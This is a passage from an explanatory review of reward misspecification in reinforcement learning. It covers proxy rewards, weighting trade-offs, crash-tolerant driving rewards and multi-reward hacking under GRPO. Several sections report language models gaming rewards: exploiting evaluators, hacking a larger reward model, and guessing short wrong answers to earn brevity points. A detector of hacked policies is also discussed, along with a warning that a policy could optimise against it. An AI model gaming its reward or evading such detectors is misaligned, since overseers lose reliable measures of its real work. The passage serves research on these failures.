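Laidlaw and colleagues re-ran three of the wrong-measure cases with five random seeds each and added two more. In one of the new cases, they trained a language model against a reward model with 70 million parameters and used one with 8 billion parameters as the true reward. In the other, a robot waters tomatoes on a grid, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered to it.

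They compared each result with an ordinary policy, such as one that imitates human drivers, past government responses to the pandemic or a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| Case | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
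| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every case, training on the proxy produced a lower true reward than the ordinary policy did. In the highway case, the true reward was about 25 times worse than from imitating human drivers. The failures weren't accidents of a single training run, but we can't tell from these results how often wrong measures fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose cases that others had already found to fail. For the simulated tasks, they also tuned the training so that hacking would occur without countermeasures. They didn't re-run any of the misweightings.

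The researchers didn't train the language model on its "true" reward because they had found that a policy could hack that too. The larger reward model measures response quality better than the smaller one, but still imperfectly.

### Why correlation is weak protection

A cautious designer might accept a measure only if it correlates with the goal. Pan and colleagues checked whether their proxies would have passed this test. For a given network size, they took one snapshot of the policy from the first 1% of training and another from the point where it earned the most proxy reward. They ran 30 episodes with each and calculated the correlation between proxy and true reward.

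Most of the correlations were positive and substantial, even where the agent had gamed the reward. They were lower in the trained snapshots than in the early ones but still high. Of the four environments in this test, only the highway merge with average speed as the proxy gave a negative correlation. The most strongly correlated pairs showed no hacking and the negatively correlated pair showed the most, but a positive correlation alone did not distinguish good proxies from bad ones.

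Part of the reason is that such a correlation compares episodes of the same policy, not different policies. Suppose three episodes of an early policy earn proxy rewards of 1, 2 and 3 and true rewards of 11, 12 and 13, while three episodes of the trained policy earn proxy rewards of 6, 7 and 8 and true rewards of 4, 5 and 6. The correlation is perfect within each policy, but training has raised the average proxy reward from 2 to 7 and cut the average true reward from 12 to 5.

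Ordinary behaviour also seldom includes the loophole. Imagine 10,000 human drivers arriving at the ramp, with invented rewards for what each of them does.

| Manoeuvre | Drivers | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge late and force others to brake hard | 3,333 | 1 | 1 |
| Merge with slight braking behind | 3,333 | 2 | 2 |
| Merge into a gap | 3,333 | 3 | 3 |
| Stop on the ramp for good | 1 | 5 | −20 |

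The correlation over these drivers is about 0.96, and their average true reward is about 2. The single driver who stopped on the ramp hardly affected the correlation, but an agent trained on the proxy will stop there every time, if it discovers that option, and earn a true reward of −20. If one driver in 100 had stopped, the correlation would have been almost exactly zero, which would have warned the designer. A few staged examples of a suspected loophole can therefore be more informative than a lot of ordinary data.

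Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in all five of their cases. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the ordinary policy, but the correlation broke down once they optimised the proxy. At the highway merge, rewards based on speed and commute time agree when the cars imitate people, but Pan and colleagues measured a negative correlation between them when their own policies controlled the cars. The correlation between two measures therefore depends on how the agent behaves, which is why some methods, covered in a later section, keep a policy close to ordinary behaviour. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a preprint survey, describes a similar pattern in language models. High proxy reward goes with real quality early in training, but superficial features dominate the score once outputs move away from the kind used to build the reward.

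### Spotting a bad policy by its distance from a trusted one

If neither small-scale tests nor correlations give reliable warning, a designer could try to recognise a bad policy after training. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this from policies that one author had labelled. A detector is given a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and must classify another policy as acceptable or problematic without access to that second policy's true reward. The trusted policies were small or medium-sized, and the one for the merge with average speed as the proxy had only four hidden units.

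Their detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its action probabilities with those the trusted policy would give in the same state. They measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities with a standard formula, either Jensen–Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance, and then take the mean or the range of these distances over the episode.

Pan and colleagues scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

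| Case | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighting | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, scope error | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, wrong measure | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighting | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID, wrong measure | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

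Each of these detectors scored below 60% in at least one case. The mean distances did worst on the two wrong measures, scoring close to chance. The range did far better in the COVID case, perhaps because the bad policies differed from the trusted one mainly on the few days when they tightened the rules early, and a mean over a 200-day episode dilutes those days.

The samples here are also small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones give only 21 pairs to rank, so getting one more pair right raises the score by almost five points. Like the KL divergence, the method would also make a policy much better than the trusted one look suspicious. Pan and colleagues suggest adding a detector to the training objective to remove bad behaviour, but they warn that the detector would have to withstand the policy optimising against it.

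### Later comparisons and language models

In the preprint *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) come closest to a larger comparison of reward designs. They varied three features of a reward: how closely it matched the true objective, how often it gave feedback and how complex it was. They gave each feature two settings and tested all eight combinations in 600 training runs in purpose-built environments. A close match reduced hacking by 31.2%, frequent feedback reduced it by 18.7%, and complexity increased it by 9.4%.

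The effect of a close match is less informative than it looks. Shihab and colleagues' detection system flags episodes partly because proxy and true reward diverge or the correlation between them drops, so a poorly matched reward will produce more "hacking" almost by definition. This problem affects the results for feedback and complexity less, though they also come from environments the researchers designed.

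Language models can show the same gap without any training on the task. In the preprint *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao rewrote a set of classic grid tasks as text. The model sees one reward in each task, and the researchers also score it on a hidden safety objective. Models earned high visible reward but did poorly on the hidden objective from the start. Reinforcement learning on the visible reward then widened the gap, because the models were already competent enough to settle on a rewarding strategy before they found a safer one. The smaller networks in Pan and colleagues' merge task, by contrast, behaved acceptably because they had not found the exploit.

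Language models also show some sign of a size threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), another preprint, reports a hacking rate of 48% for models with 7 billion parameters and 65% for models with 14 billion. Hacking became visible only at sizes where direct probes also found that the model had learned about the evaluator and how to exploit it. Three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar rates, between 45% and 50%, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one developer's models. However, the evidence comes from a single environment, and a handful of sizes can locate a threshold only roughly.

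Developers who train language models on mathematics and code must also choose a measure. A mathematics grader typically ignores the intermediate steps and may misread the final answer, and unit tests check only some of what a program should do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a preprint that discusses both, classifies the errors in such rewards and argues that some can help training, whereas the pacifist run in Riverraid was merely harmless. None of these language-model studies sorts its results into misweightings, wrong measures and scope errors, so they can't show whether the pattern in Pan and colleagues' nine rewards holds for language models.

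## How do weights set the trades an agent will make?

A designer who has chosen sound measures still has to decide how much weight to give each one. In a weighted sum, the agent benefits from trading one measure for another whenever the gain on the first, times its weight, exceeds the loss on the second, times its weight. The ratio of the two weights therefore determines how large a gain on one measure is needed to make up for a loss on the other. The car that earned 1 per minute saved and lost 3 per hard stop would benefit from a hard stop whenever it saved more than three minutes. Doubling both weights leaves that threshold unchanged, although it may affect how well a particular algorithm learns.

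The weights also fix the rate at which the agent trades one measure for another, however often it makes the trade. A passenger might accept one hard stop to save four minutes but refuse twenty to save eighty. Under the weighted sum, however, the second trade is exactly twenty times as good as the first.

### Units, spread and frequency

The effect of a weight depends on the unit of its measure. Suppose a developer scores a language model's answers for accuracy from 0 to 100 and for politeness from 0 to 1, and gives both a weight of 1. One point of accuracy then makes up for the whole difference between a rude answer and a perfectly polite one. Politeness would need a weight of 100 for the two full ranges to count equally.

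The trades also depend on how far the agent can move each measure. If the questions are so easy that every answer scores between 80 and 80.5 for accuracy, while politeness still varies from 0 to 1, the same equal weights favour politeness. A measure's influence is roughly its weight multiplied by its spread over the outcomes the agent can reach. This spread changes during training. For example, once every answer is polite, only accuracy distinguishes them. Some training methods rescale rewards by their spread within a group of answers, which can cause other failures, covered in the next section.

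In published rewards, the stated weight on a measure can be far from the rate at which an agent will trade that measure for another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined the rewards in 10 of them closely. The reward published with CARLA, a driving simulator, adds 1 for every metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for complete collision damage, with damage measured on a scale from 0 to 1. One metre of progress therefore offsets the penalty for wrecking 50,000 cars. The weight would be less strange if damage were counted in much smaller units.

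Another reward, from a driving system called CIRL, subtracts 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian and adds the car's speed in kilometres per hour. At 60 km/h, the collision penalty is larger than a single speed reward, but the car receives the speed reward ten times a second and the penalty only once. Driving at that speed for a sixth of a second therefore offsets the penalty.

Overlapping measures also change the rate at which an agent will trade one outcome for another. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs. This counts damage to the car twice, although neither weight shows it.

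Many designers don't state any weights. Most of the driving rewards in Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, simply add up their terms. The units then set the weights, so it is not quite accurate to object, as the review does, that safety gets the same weight as progress. For example, one plain sum in Knox and colleagues' review includes a crash term in the thousands and a time term of 0.1 per step. Abouelazm and colleagues add that a collision penalty is hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other terms. They found no intuitive guidelines for balancing the terms.

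### Balanced outcomes that no weights select

Some outcomes that an agent can achieve are not optimal under any choice of positive weights. Suppose an agent can achieve only three outcomes, scored on two measures: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The designer wants (4, 4), perhaps because a result that scores zero on either measure is useless.

| Outcome | Weights 1 and 1 | Weights 2 and 1 | Weights 1 and 2 |
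|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| (0, 10) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| (4, 4) | 8 | 12 | 12 |

No positive weights make the balanced outcome, (4, 4), score highest. To beat (10, 0), it needs 4w1 + 4w2 to exceed 10w1, so w2 must be more than 1.5 times w1. To beat (0, 10), w1 must be more than 1.5 times w2. Both conditions can't hold at once. If a designer adjusts the weights to find a compromise, the agent will switch from one extreme to the other as the weights cross the point where they are equal.

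On a graph, the point (4, 4) lies below the straight line that joins the other two, which passes through (5, 5). If the balanced outcome were (6, 6), above the line, any ratio of weights between 2/3 and 3/2 would select it. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the general rule that a weighted sum can select only outcomes on the convex hull, which in this field means the outer edge of points that are best for some weights. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions, and they pick only the extremes when the best available outcomes curve inward.

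An agent that can act at random has more options. If it chooses (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half, it averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both measures. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) relies on a result of this kind by Lu and colleagues. If the agent can use any policy whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, the set of achievable average returns has no inward curves, and weights can reach every efficient trade-off. This may not help the designer much, because each individual result is still one of the two extremes. At equal weights, the mixture also scores 10, the same as either extreme, so training does not favor it.

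A different rule for combining the measures, the weighted Tchebycheff rule, can select (4, 4). It picks the outcome whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. If the ideal is (10, 10) and the weights are equal, the largest shortfall is 10 for each extreme and 6 for the balanced outcome, so the rule selects the balanced one. The rule is hard to use in reinforcement learning because standard algorithms rely on adding the reward earned so far to the reward still to come, and largest shortfalls can't be added this way.

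The Tchebycheff rule also doesn't always work better in practice. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compared it with the weighted sum in small discrete environments, using 11 settings of the weights. Agents trained with the weighted sum had trouble finding solutions on inward-curving parts of the frontier, as expected, but agents trained with the Tchebycheff rule also lost some solutions they had found earlier in training. An algorithm that tracked the whole set of trade-offs found most of them.

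The limit matters only if the measures conflict. *Harmony Harness* (2026), a preprint on automatically improving the software around AI agents, makes this point about its own tests. On one security benchmark, the search at first held two versions of the software, neither better than the other on both objectives. By the last round, a single version was best on both, so any positive weights would have chosen it.

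### Crashing halfway against staying parked

Knox and colleagues tested driving rewards by comparing trips that almost anyone would rank in the same order. In one comparison, a car either drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination or stays safely parked. Of the ten rewards they examined closely, they could estimate totals for both trips under nine, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher score.

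Under the CARLA reward, for example, a 1 km trip earns about 1,003 if the car arrives, 501 if it crashes halfway and 0 if it never moves. These estimates depend on assumed distances and speeds, but the gaps are large enough to tolerate large errors in those assumptions. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-road safety standards.

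Under these rewards, arriving safely scores higher than crashing, so a car that could drive without risk would do so. The fault matters when a safe arrival is uncertain, because the agent has no reason to decline a trip that will probably end in a collision.

Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash under each of nine reward functions before driving scored no better than staying parked. All nine crash rates were higher than that of a legally drunk US driver aged 16 or 17. Even the lowest was about 2,000 times their estimate for the drunk teenager. That estimate is rough, because it multiplies the rate of police-reported crashes for the age group by 37 to account for alcohol, but no plausible correction would close a gap that large.

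### Calculating the tolerated risk

Let p be the probability that the car arrives and 1 − p the probability that it crashes halfway. Driving and staying parked have the same expected return, G, when

G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash at which the agent is indifferent:

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrive) − G(parked)]

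Suppose a car earns 100 for completing a 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked and −1,000 for crashing. Ten successful trips then offset one crash. If the crash happens halfway through a trip, the car breaks even with staying parked at one crash every 10.5 × 10 = 105 km. A policy that crashes every 110 km therefore scores higher than not driving, even though a penalty ten times the reward may have looked severe.

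Knox and colleagues' estimates imply about 2,000 km per collision for a drunk teenager and about 75,000 km for a sober one. If the designer wants at least 500,000 km per collision, the car has to complete 49,999.5 successful trips for each crash, and the penalty has to be 4,999,950, about 5,000 times the original.

The other terms affect the result too. If the designer adds a penalty for delay, so that a parked car ends with −50, the ratio falls to 950/150 and the tolerated distance between collisions drops from 105 km to about 68 km. The reward now favours a more dangerous policy, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

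The most cautious of the nine published rewards, from a system called LeTS-Drive, has the same problem. At the average speed in its experiments, a crash costs about 2,300, while each step of a tenth of a second costs 0.1. But a successful trip is only 40 metres long, and a car that waits until time runs out loses 120. The indifference point is about 25 successful trips per crash, which amounts to just 1.02 km. (Knox and colleagues' appendix prints a return of −515.71 for the crash, but their formula gives about −2,342, and only this second value leads to their final figure.)

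### Can a penalty be too large to learn from?

Knox and colleagues discuss the objection that realistic crash penalties may stop an agent from learning to drive. An agent that is still learning crashes often, so if the penalty is large enough, it correctly learns that staying parked scores better than its current policy. It then stops moving and gets no practice.

In the example above, a policy that crashes once every 1,000 km completes 99.5 successful trips per crash, for a total reward of 9,950. With a crash penalty of 1,000, driving yields a net gain and the agent can continue to improve, whereas a penalty of 5 million makes driving a net loss.

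Knox and colleagues reply that the designer could start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or could add temporary rewards to help the agent learn. They also argue that a lenient penalty is a poor solution, because the penalty that discourages collisions without discouraging driving depends on how good the current policy is, and the definition of the task shouldn't depend on that. They suggest setting the true penalty to reflect acceptable risk on real roads, then starting training with a much smaller penalty and raising it to the true value as the agent improves, so that the agent ends up trained on the intended reward.

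This seems right in principle. A single weight often has to both specify what matters and make learning possible, and this separates the two. But Knox and colleagues didn't test the schedule, and they leave it to later work to show that agents can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

One proposed way to avoid arbitrary weights is to express every outcome in money, so that outcomes can be added directly. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure for weighing small changes in the risk of death against financial costs. Designers still need exchange rates between outcomes, but they can take some of them from public estimates that others can examine, instead of adjusting them until a simulated car behaves well.

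### Tuning weights by trial and error

Designers usually try some weights, watch the trained agent and adjust the weights. All eight groups of authors who described their design process to Knox and colleagues worked this way. In a later survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward.

That survey comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which also studies the practice in a small simulated world. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step. The true objective is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The designer sets four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

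Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 versions of this reward and ranked the versions by how well the agents did on the true objective. They then changed how heavily the learning algorithm discounted later rewards, or how fast it learned, and ranked the versions again. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The values were between 0.04 and 0.12, so how well a reward worked under one setting barely predicted how well it would work under another.

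Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. Twenty-two of them tried several and submitted one that worked in at least the easier layouts. For 15 of these 22 (68%), another reward they had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms than the one they submitted. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting the reward to the choice of algorithm or settings.

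The 68% depends on how failure is defined. A difference of 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 episodes, only four per episode, counted as clearly better, and losing under one of the three algorithms was enough to count as a failure. Some failures were far larger. One participant tried a reward that gave about 28 fed steps per episode with one of the algorithms, then submitted a reward that gave 0.2.

Of the 30 participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least one layout. Even a perfect optimiser would fail there, so the problem lies in the reward rather than the learning algorithm. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. These weights seem to rank the four conditions sensibly, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

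By a rough calculation, the agent earns more by staying at the water than by going to the food and back. Suppose the food is nine steps away and the agent eats for ten steps before it gets thirsty. It earns 2.7 walking there and 10 eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps. Staying at the water for 28 steps earns 8.4.

Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the invalid rewards. Relative weights that seem right for a single step can be badly wrong when the agent can collect one of the rewards at every step.

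### Checking a reward against preferences

Instead of judging weights by eye, a designer can check whether the resulting reward ranks whole episodes as people do. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this idea into a number, the trajectory alignment coefficient. A person ranks some trajectories, meaning complete records of what an agent did, and the coefficient compares this ranking with the one the reward produces. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a preprint that extends the method to learned rewards, gives the formula as

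(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's judgement and under the reward, and Q is the number that have opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's judgement. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The method detects the fault that Knox and colleagues found in the CARLA reward. A person would rank arriving first, staying parked second and crashing last, but the reward ranks crashing second and staying parked last. The two rankings agree on two pairs and disagree on one, with no ties, so the coefficient is 1/3.

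The coefficient counts disagreements regardless of their severity, and it can test only the comparisons someone thought to include. The reward of 100 for arriving, 0 for parking and −1,000 for crashing ranks all three trips correctly and scores a perfect 1, even though it permits a crash every 105 km. The 2025 version also accepts probability distributions over trajectories, so the designer could test the reward better by asking people to choose between staying parked and a policy that crashes once every 1,000 km. Anyone who wants 500,000 km between collisions would choose to stay parked, but driving has the higher expected reward.

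The hard part is finding the comparisons that matter. Abouelazm and colleagues similarly object that Knox and colleagues' checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They suggest using software that automatically generates dangerous scenarios as a first step.

### Paying for a means to the goal

The agent that drank forever was rewarded for drinking, which was useful only as preparation for eating. Knox and colleagues found that at least 13 of the 19 publications they reviewed also rewarded means to an end, such as staying near the centre of the lane or overtaking other cars. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small weight on a means can produce the worst possible behaviour.

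One example has three states. In the common state, the agent earns nothing, and an attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. If it succeeds, the agent reaches the means state, which has a true reward of −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal state, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The right policy is always to move. Staying in the means state forever gives an average true reward of −1, the lowest possible.

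Suppose M is 100, ε is 0.01, and the proxy gives a reward of 5 for the means instead of −1. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and yields 105 in proxy reward. Staying at the means for 102 steps yields 510. The agent therefore stays at the means instead of going on to the goal, although the goal gives twenty times as much reward per visit.

How small would the reward for the means have to be? If the common state pays nothing, staying beats moving when

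reward for the means > ε / (1 + ε) × reward for the goal.

With ε at 0.01, the threshold is about 1% of the goal's reward. If ε were 0.2, it would be about 17%, and the 5 would do no harm. So the safe weight on a means depends on how often the agent can return to the goal, which the designer may not know when setting the weight.

Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result for this example, using proxies that mix the true reward with each state's value. A state's value is the reward an optimal agent can expect from that state onwards, relative to its average. However small the share of value in the mixture, the best policy under the proxy stays at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M at 100 and ε at 0.01, a share of about 2% is enough.

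Such mixtures can arise without anyone adding a reward for progress. People comparing two short clips of behaviour tend to favour the one that ends in a promising position, but a common method of learning rewards assumes they judge only what happened in the clips. Marklund and colleagues show that if people compare single steps in this way, then even with unlimited data the method learns the value of each state and uses it as the reward.

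They name two conditions that make an environment sensitive to the error. Some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and others have a high value and a reward well below average but the agent can visit them often. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge comes close to meeting these conditions. The player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, and completing the level ends the game, so the agent can never return to the goal. In an earlier study, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward for this game, and the agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

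The block-stacking robot's reward was safer because a finished stack kept earning it at every step, so stacking remained the best policy.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to occur much more widely, but they say that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value. The Atari case shows that the failure can happen but gives little evidence of how often it does.

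A designer who knows which rewards are for means can use a standard remedy, which Marklund and colleagues trace to Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). The designer rewards changes in progress instead of being in a promising state. The agent might gain 5 for reaching the means, gain nothing for staying there, and lose 5 for going back to the start without reaching the goal. The rewards around any loop then add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. This would have prevented another failure Marklund and colleagues describe, in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned reward for moving closer to its destination and circled it indefinitely. The remedy is harder to apply to a reward learned from human choices, where nobody has separated the means from the ends.

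## Can sound measures fail because of how they are combined?

The failures described so far began with a poor measure, an omission or a badly set weight. Two preprints from the autumn of 2026 report failures in which each measure can be reasonable but combining them causes harm. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for a response under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). One problem was to find the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. A model trained on correctness alone reached the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens, while a model trained on the sum of the two rewards wrote eight tokens and answered 1.

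Both measures are reasonable, since people want correct answers and usually prefer short ones. Guessing did not earn the highest possible sum, because a short correct answer would have earned both points. The model learned to guess partly because of the weights and partly because of how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### How GRPO scores a response

Two algorithms, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), dominate the reinforcement learning of language models, according to Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a preprint survey. PPO trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and compares each response with the rest of its group:

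advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Developers who have several measures usually add them up and then apply this formula to the total. Because the algorithm uses only the total, it treats a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same if both earn one point.

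### A model with two ways to earn reward

Li and colleagues analyse the failure in a deliberately small model with one prompt and two measures, each either satisfied or not. Correctness is the primary measure, the one that measures the task itself, and brevity is the auxiliary measure. The policy can attempt the problem, guess briefly, or do nothing, which earns no reward.

The guess and the attempt have the same chance, η, of producing an answer that is both correct and brief. When the answer is not both, the guess still earns the brevity point, while the attempt earns the correctness point only with probability ρ. Under the plain sum, the guess therefore earns (1 − η)(1 − ρ) more points on average. For instance, if η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, the guess averages 1.1 points and the attempt 1.01.

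Theorem 1 applies to *symmetric* rules for combining the two measures, meaning rules that give the same result if the measures are swapped. The rule must also reward satisfying one measure more than satisfying neither, and satisfying both at least as much as satisfying one. If η and ρ are both below 1, GRPO's average update then drives the probability of guessing towards 1, even if the policy initially strongly favours the attempt.

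In one simulation with these values of η and ρ, the policy began by doing nothing half the time, attempting the problem 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. It first attempted more often, which looked like progress, but then shifted to guessing, and after about 10,000 updates it guessed 99% of the time. If the true objective gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, an attempt is worth 0.83 and a guess 0.19.

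This is partly ordinary misweighting, because the plain sum values a short wrong answer as highly as a long correct one, and few designers would agree with that. A designer who did agree would have no reason to object to the outcome, so Li and colleagues count it as hacking only if the attempt scores higher under the true objective. The theorem also shows that starting with a good policy does not prevent the hacking.

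The theorem describes average updates, without the randomness of sampling, and convergence can be extremely slow. With η at 0.8 and ρ at 0.5, one simulation took a million updates, whereas the experiments below ran for 500. The theorem also holds ρ fixed, but a real model can get better at solving problems as it trains, so it might learn to solve them before guessing takes over.

### Why a small weight may not be enough

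Giving brevity less weight reduces the incentive to guess but may not remove it. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and brevity 0.1, and no response can satisfy both. A guess earns 0.1 for certain and an attempt earns 0.9 with probability ρ, so guessing has the higher expected reward when 0.9ρ is less than 0.1, meaning the model solves the problem less than one time in nine. The calculation is similar to the one for the car that could drive or stay parked, but a training set contains problems of many difficulties, so a weight that is safe for most of them can still favour guessing on the hardest.

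GRPO can also fail on problems that the model solves more often than that. If none of the eight responses in a group is correct and four are brief, a brevity weight of 0.1 gives the brief responses a reward of 0.1 and the others 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 for the brief responses and −1 for the others. With a brevity weight of 0.5, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, and the advantages are the same. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight, so even a weight of 0.001 would produce these advantages.

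The weight matters only in groups that contain a correct answer. Suppose the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, four of the eight responses are brief guesses that are always wrong, and the other four are attempts that each have a 20% chance of success.

| Correct answers in the group | How often this happens | Advantage of each guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 41% | −0.22 |
| 2 | 15% | −0.48 |
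| 3 | 3% | −0.72 |
| 4 | 0.2% | −1.00 |

An attempt earns 0.18 on average and a guess only 0.1. But GRPO makes guessing more likely, because the average advantage is about +0.2 for a guess and about −0.2 for an attempt. A guess has a large positive advantage when every attempt fails, and only a small negative one when an attempt succeeds.

Li and colleagues also ran their model numerically with many weights and success rates, without proving general results. They again assumed that no response satisfies both measures. At success rates of 20% or less, the policy ended up guessing even if brevity had a thousandth of the weight of correctness and the policy initially attempted the problem 85% of the time. If the policy initially guessed 60% of the time, the same happened at success rates up to 45%. At success rates of 75% and above, the policy did not end up guessing as long as brevity had less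 weight than correctness.

A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. In the same model, this restores the threshold of one in nine for weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Even with this change, the plain sum favours guessing at every success rate below 100%.

### Brevity, speed and negative answers

Li and colleagues then trained two versions of the Qwen3 language model, with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. One auxiliary measure rewarded responses under 200 tokens. Another rewarded any negative final answer, although the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. The table gives pass@4, the share of held-out problems that a model solves at least once in four attempts.

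| Training reward | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answer | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.140 |
| Correctness alone | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Plain sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.138 | 0.026 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 0.616 | 0.202 | 0.040 |
| Auxiliary credit only if correct | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.453 | 0.494 |

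With the plain sum and the brevity reward, both models ended up averaging nine tokens, just enough for a guessed number in the answer template. The 4B model still beat its untrained version, but the untrained score is probably misleading because that model averaged 497 tokens with a limit of 512 and must often have run out of tokens. The comparison with training on correctness alone is more informative. It shows that the brevity reward kept the model from solving about two-thirds of the problems it could have learned to solve.

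In the negative-answer setting, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the 4B model from collapsing into negative answers, but not the 1.7B model. The threshold of one in nine doesn't explain the difference, because both models began below it, answering correctly about 5% and 7% of the time. Perhaps the larger model became good at the problems before it had produced many negative answers. At 1.7B, Li and colleagues tried reducing the auxiliary weight from 0.5 down to 0.1, as in the brevity case. Every run still ended with nearly 100% negative answers, though smaller weights delayed this.

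The negative-answer reward is hardly a sound measure, since it usually rewards a wrong answer. Li and colleagues use it to imitate a loophole in a grader. The brevity results and those of a similar programming experiment bear more directly on whether sound measures can fail. In the programming experiment, the auxiliary measure rewarded programs that ran in under 60 milliseconds, a limit that some correct programs meet. The plain sum lowered pass@4 for the 4B model from 0.593 to 0.350, below the untrained model's 0.459, because the model wrote fast but incorrect programs. When the limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, pass@4 fell to 0.108.

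A larger, 30-billion-parameter model did better for a while. Its single-attempt accuracy was 0.708 when it was trained on correctness alone. With the brevity reward added, its answers shrank to nine tokens early in training, but it recovered and, after further swings, finished at 0.579. With the negative-answer reward, its accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044, a failure that a developer who stopped checking halfway would have missed.

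All these auxiliary rewards are synthetic. A sharp cut-off at 200 tokens is cruder than the length penalties a careful developer might use, and even 30 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. The experiments show that the failure is easy to produce in small models with simple rewards, but not how often it occurs in commercial training.

### When format and length crowd out accuracy

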